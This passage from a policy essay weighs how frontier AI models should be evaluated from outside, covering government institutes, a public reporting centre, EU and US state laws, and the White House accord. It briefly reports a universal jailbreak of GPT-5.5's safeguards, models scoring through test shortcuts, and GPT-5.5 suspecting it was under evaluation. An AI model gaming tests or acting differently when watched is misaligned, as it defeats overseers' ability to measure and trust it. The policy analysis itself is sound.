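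Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June lets the US government review powerful models for up to 30 days before launch, but participation is voluntary for companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a well-funded public body, also depends on developers' cooperation. OpenAI acknowledges that the institute's experts discovered a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards.

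The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act, which lets it evaluate general-purpose models through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules from April 2026 specify that this includes the model's weights, the computers that run it, and any access the developer gives its own employees, according to Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that supports the broader access.

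Taxpayers fund all these bodies. Their main weakness is political control, as the halt to CAISI's published assessments showed. Only selected companies know what is in the White House's testing framework, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Government testers also focus on national security, so they are unlikely to spend much time testing for false legal advice.

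### A coordination centre open to any tester

A coordination centre would accept reports from anyone, check them, pass them to the affected companies and set a publication date. Longpre and colleagues argue that policy debates focus too much on pre-release testing by developers' staff and contractors, and that outsiders can react quickly to new problems.

CERT/CC and FLARE-AI already do some of the work of such a centre, but CERT/CC deals mainly with security, and FLARE-AI does not keep or check reports. A full centre could also take reports of bias and false advice, and record each as open until someone retests the product. Researchers could then count unanswered findings without searching through company announcements.

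The centre could not compel developers to act, although it could publish their failure to respond. It would also lack access to their internal systems. Its funding is not settled, but a levy on developers would suit work that mainly concerns their products. Its weakest point would be checking reports, because a centre that anyone can use will attract the same flood of submissions that overwhelmed curl.

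### What the law requires and what companies have promised

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already bind developers, but neither requires them to hire an outside evaluator.

| | Outside evaluation | Incident reports from developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No duty to use outsiders, but developers must test models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Binding |
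| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must use outside evaluators unless a model is as safe as one already assessed, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator | Usually within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary to sign |
| California SB 53 | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | No duty to use outsiders | Within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
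| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large developers must commission an annual compliance audit from January 2028 | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Creates approved IVOs, but nobody has to hire one | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Signatories pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None | Pledge without penalties |

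The Illinois law follows the same basic model as those in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the audit is new. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the state can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, those maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue.

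The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, explaining the redactions where it safely can.

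The auditor has to check compliance but does not have to test the model. Checking compliance largely means checking that the developer follows the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a developer with a vague framework may pass more easily than one that has made ambitious commitments.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. It covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with some cases where a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. Members of the public can report the same kinds of incident, but officials are only required to review developers' reports.

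The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They pledged four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

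Under the AI accord signed by President Trump and industry leaders, outsiders are to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports. An auditor could therefore approve a weak filter because it works as designed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out.

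### Whether the law should require outside evaluation

The best argument for a legal mandate is that without one, companies set the terms, and an evaluator that objects can only decline to take part. A mandate would also put careful developers at less of a competitive disadvantage, because a developer that allowed evaluators four weeks would know that its competitors had to do the same.

The European think tank interface notes that EU law already requires outside evaluation in other industries, including annual audits of the largest online platforms and assessments of products such as syringes and boilers. The platform audits are a better comparison for AI evaluation than boiler inspections, because the EU imposed them when the auditors were still new to the work, whereas boiler inspectors know which pressures are dangerous.

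One objection is that evaluation methods are immature, and OpenAI gives examples. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR excluded successes that exploited shortcuts in the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found that giving models ten times the computing budget improved their performance in simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. In one Apollo test, 52% of samples showed signs that GPT-5.5 suspected its alignment was being evaluated.

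These problems are a good reason not to make a product's release depend on a single score, but a much weaker reason to oppose a law that requires access, adequate time, a published description of the methods, and a response to each serious finding. Evaluators can improve their methods faster if they can examine the systems properly.

There are also too few evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators' close ties to developers' staff could lead to a narrow view of the risks. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require IVOs to assess the largest developers every six months. If that requirement took effect before there were enough good evaluators, regulators might have to license weak ones. Illinois's delay of about 18 months between signing and the first audits is a sensible compromise, because people have a reason to train if they know there will be work.

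Mandatory audits can also become a formality. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The Illinois audit could have the same problem if auditors only confirm that a developer has the right documents. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting auditors choose some of their own tests.

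Companies may also use a passed audit to defend themselves against lawsuits. Under SB 813, a court hearing a claim that an AI product caused harm must treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive. Connecticut's pilot offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A federal discussion draft would protect IVOs themselves from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct.

Giving companies some credit for passing a hard test is reasonable because it encourages them to take one. But a company might present a short or narrow test as proof of care, so a court should see how long the evaluators had, what they could examine and what they left out.

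*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* objects more broadly that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. If a government can act only after an evaluator demonstrates danger, a company can release a model whenever the evaluator runs out of time. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic that would allow government action only after an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. A mandate could avoid this problem by requiring the developer to show that its safeguards work and treating missing evidence as a reason for delay, at least for the most dangerous capabilities.

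### How the designs compare

The table compares the five designs as their supporters describe them or, where they already exist, as they work now.

| | Permission | Access | Independence | Openness | Capacity to check reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements | Invited evaluators only | Deepest so far, but on the developer's terms | Weak, because the developer can end the agreement | Varies, often with redactions | Left to the developer |
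| Professional auditors | Auditors under contract | Deep and confidential | Moderate, if an oversight body can punish lenient auditors | Summary or redacted report | Can verify fixes, but does not handle public reports |
| Licensed IVOs | Approved organisations, usually by invitation | Strong if the law compels it, which SB 813 does not | Moderate, but weaker if companies choose and pay | Public statement under Kalkar and colleagues' plan | Can retest fixes, but does not handle public reports |
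| Government institutes | Government staff and contractors | Voluntary in the United States and Britain, compulsory in the EU | Strong towards developers, weak towards politicians | Currently poor in the United States | Limited, and focused on severe risks |
| Coordination centre | Anyone, if developers or the law protect testers | Usually an ordinary account | Strong, if developers do not control the money | Publication after a deadline | Its main job, and its likely bottleneck |

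A coordination centre and auditors with legal access would complement each other. If 30 tenants in different states reported that a chatbot gave them the wrong eviction deadline, the centre could confirm the errors and publish them, but it could not tell how many other tenants had received bad advice. An auditor with access to the developer's records could measure the error rate in a random sample of conversations about evictions, then measure it again after the fix.
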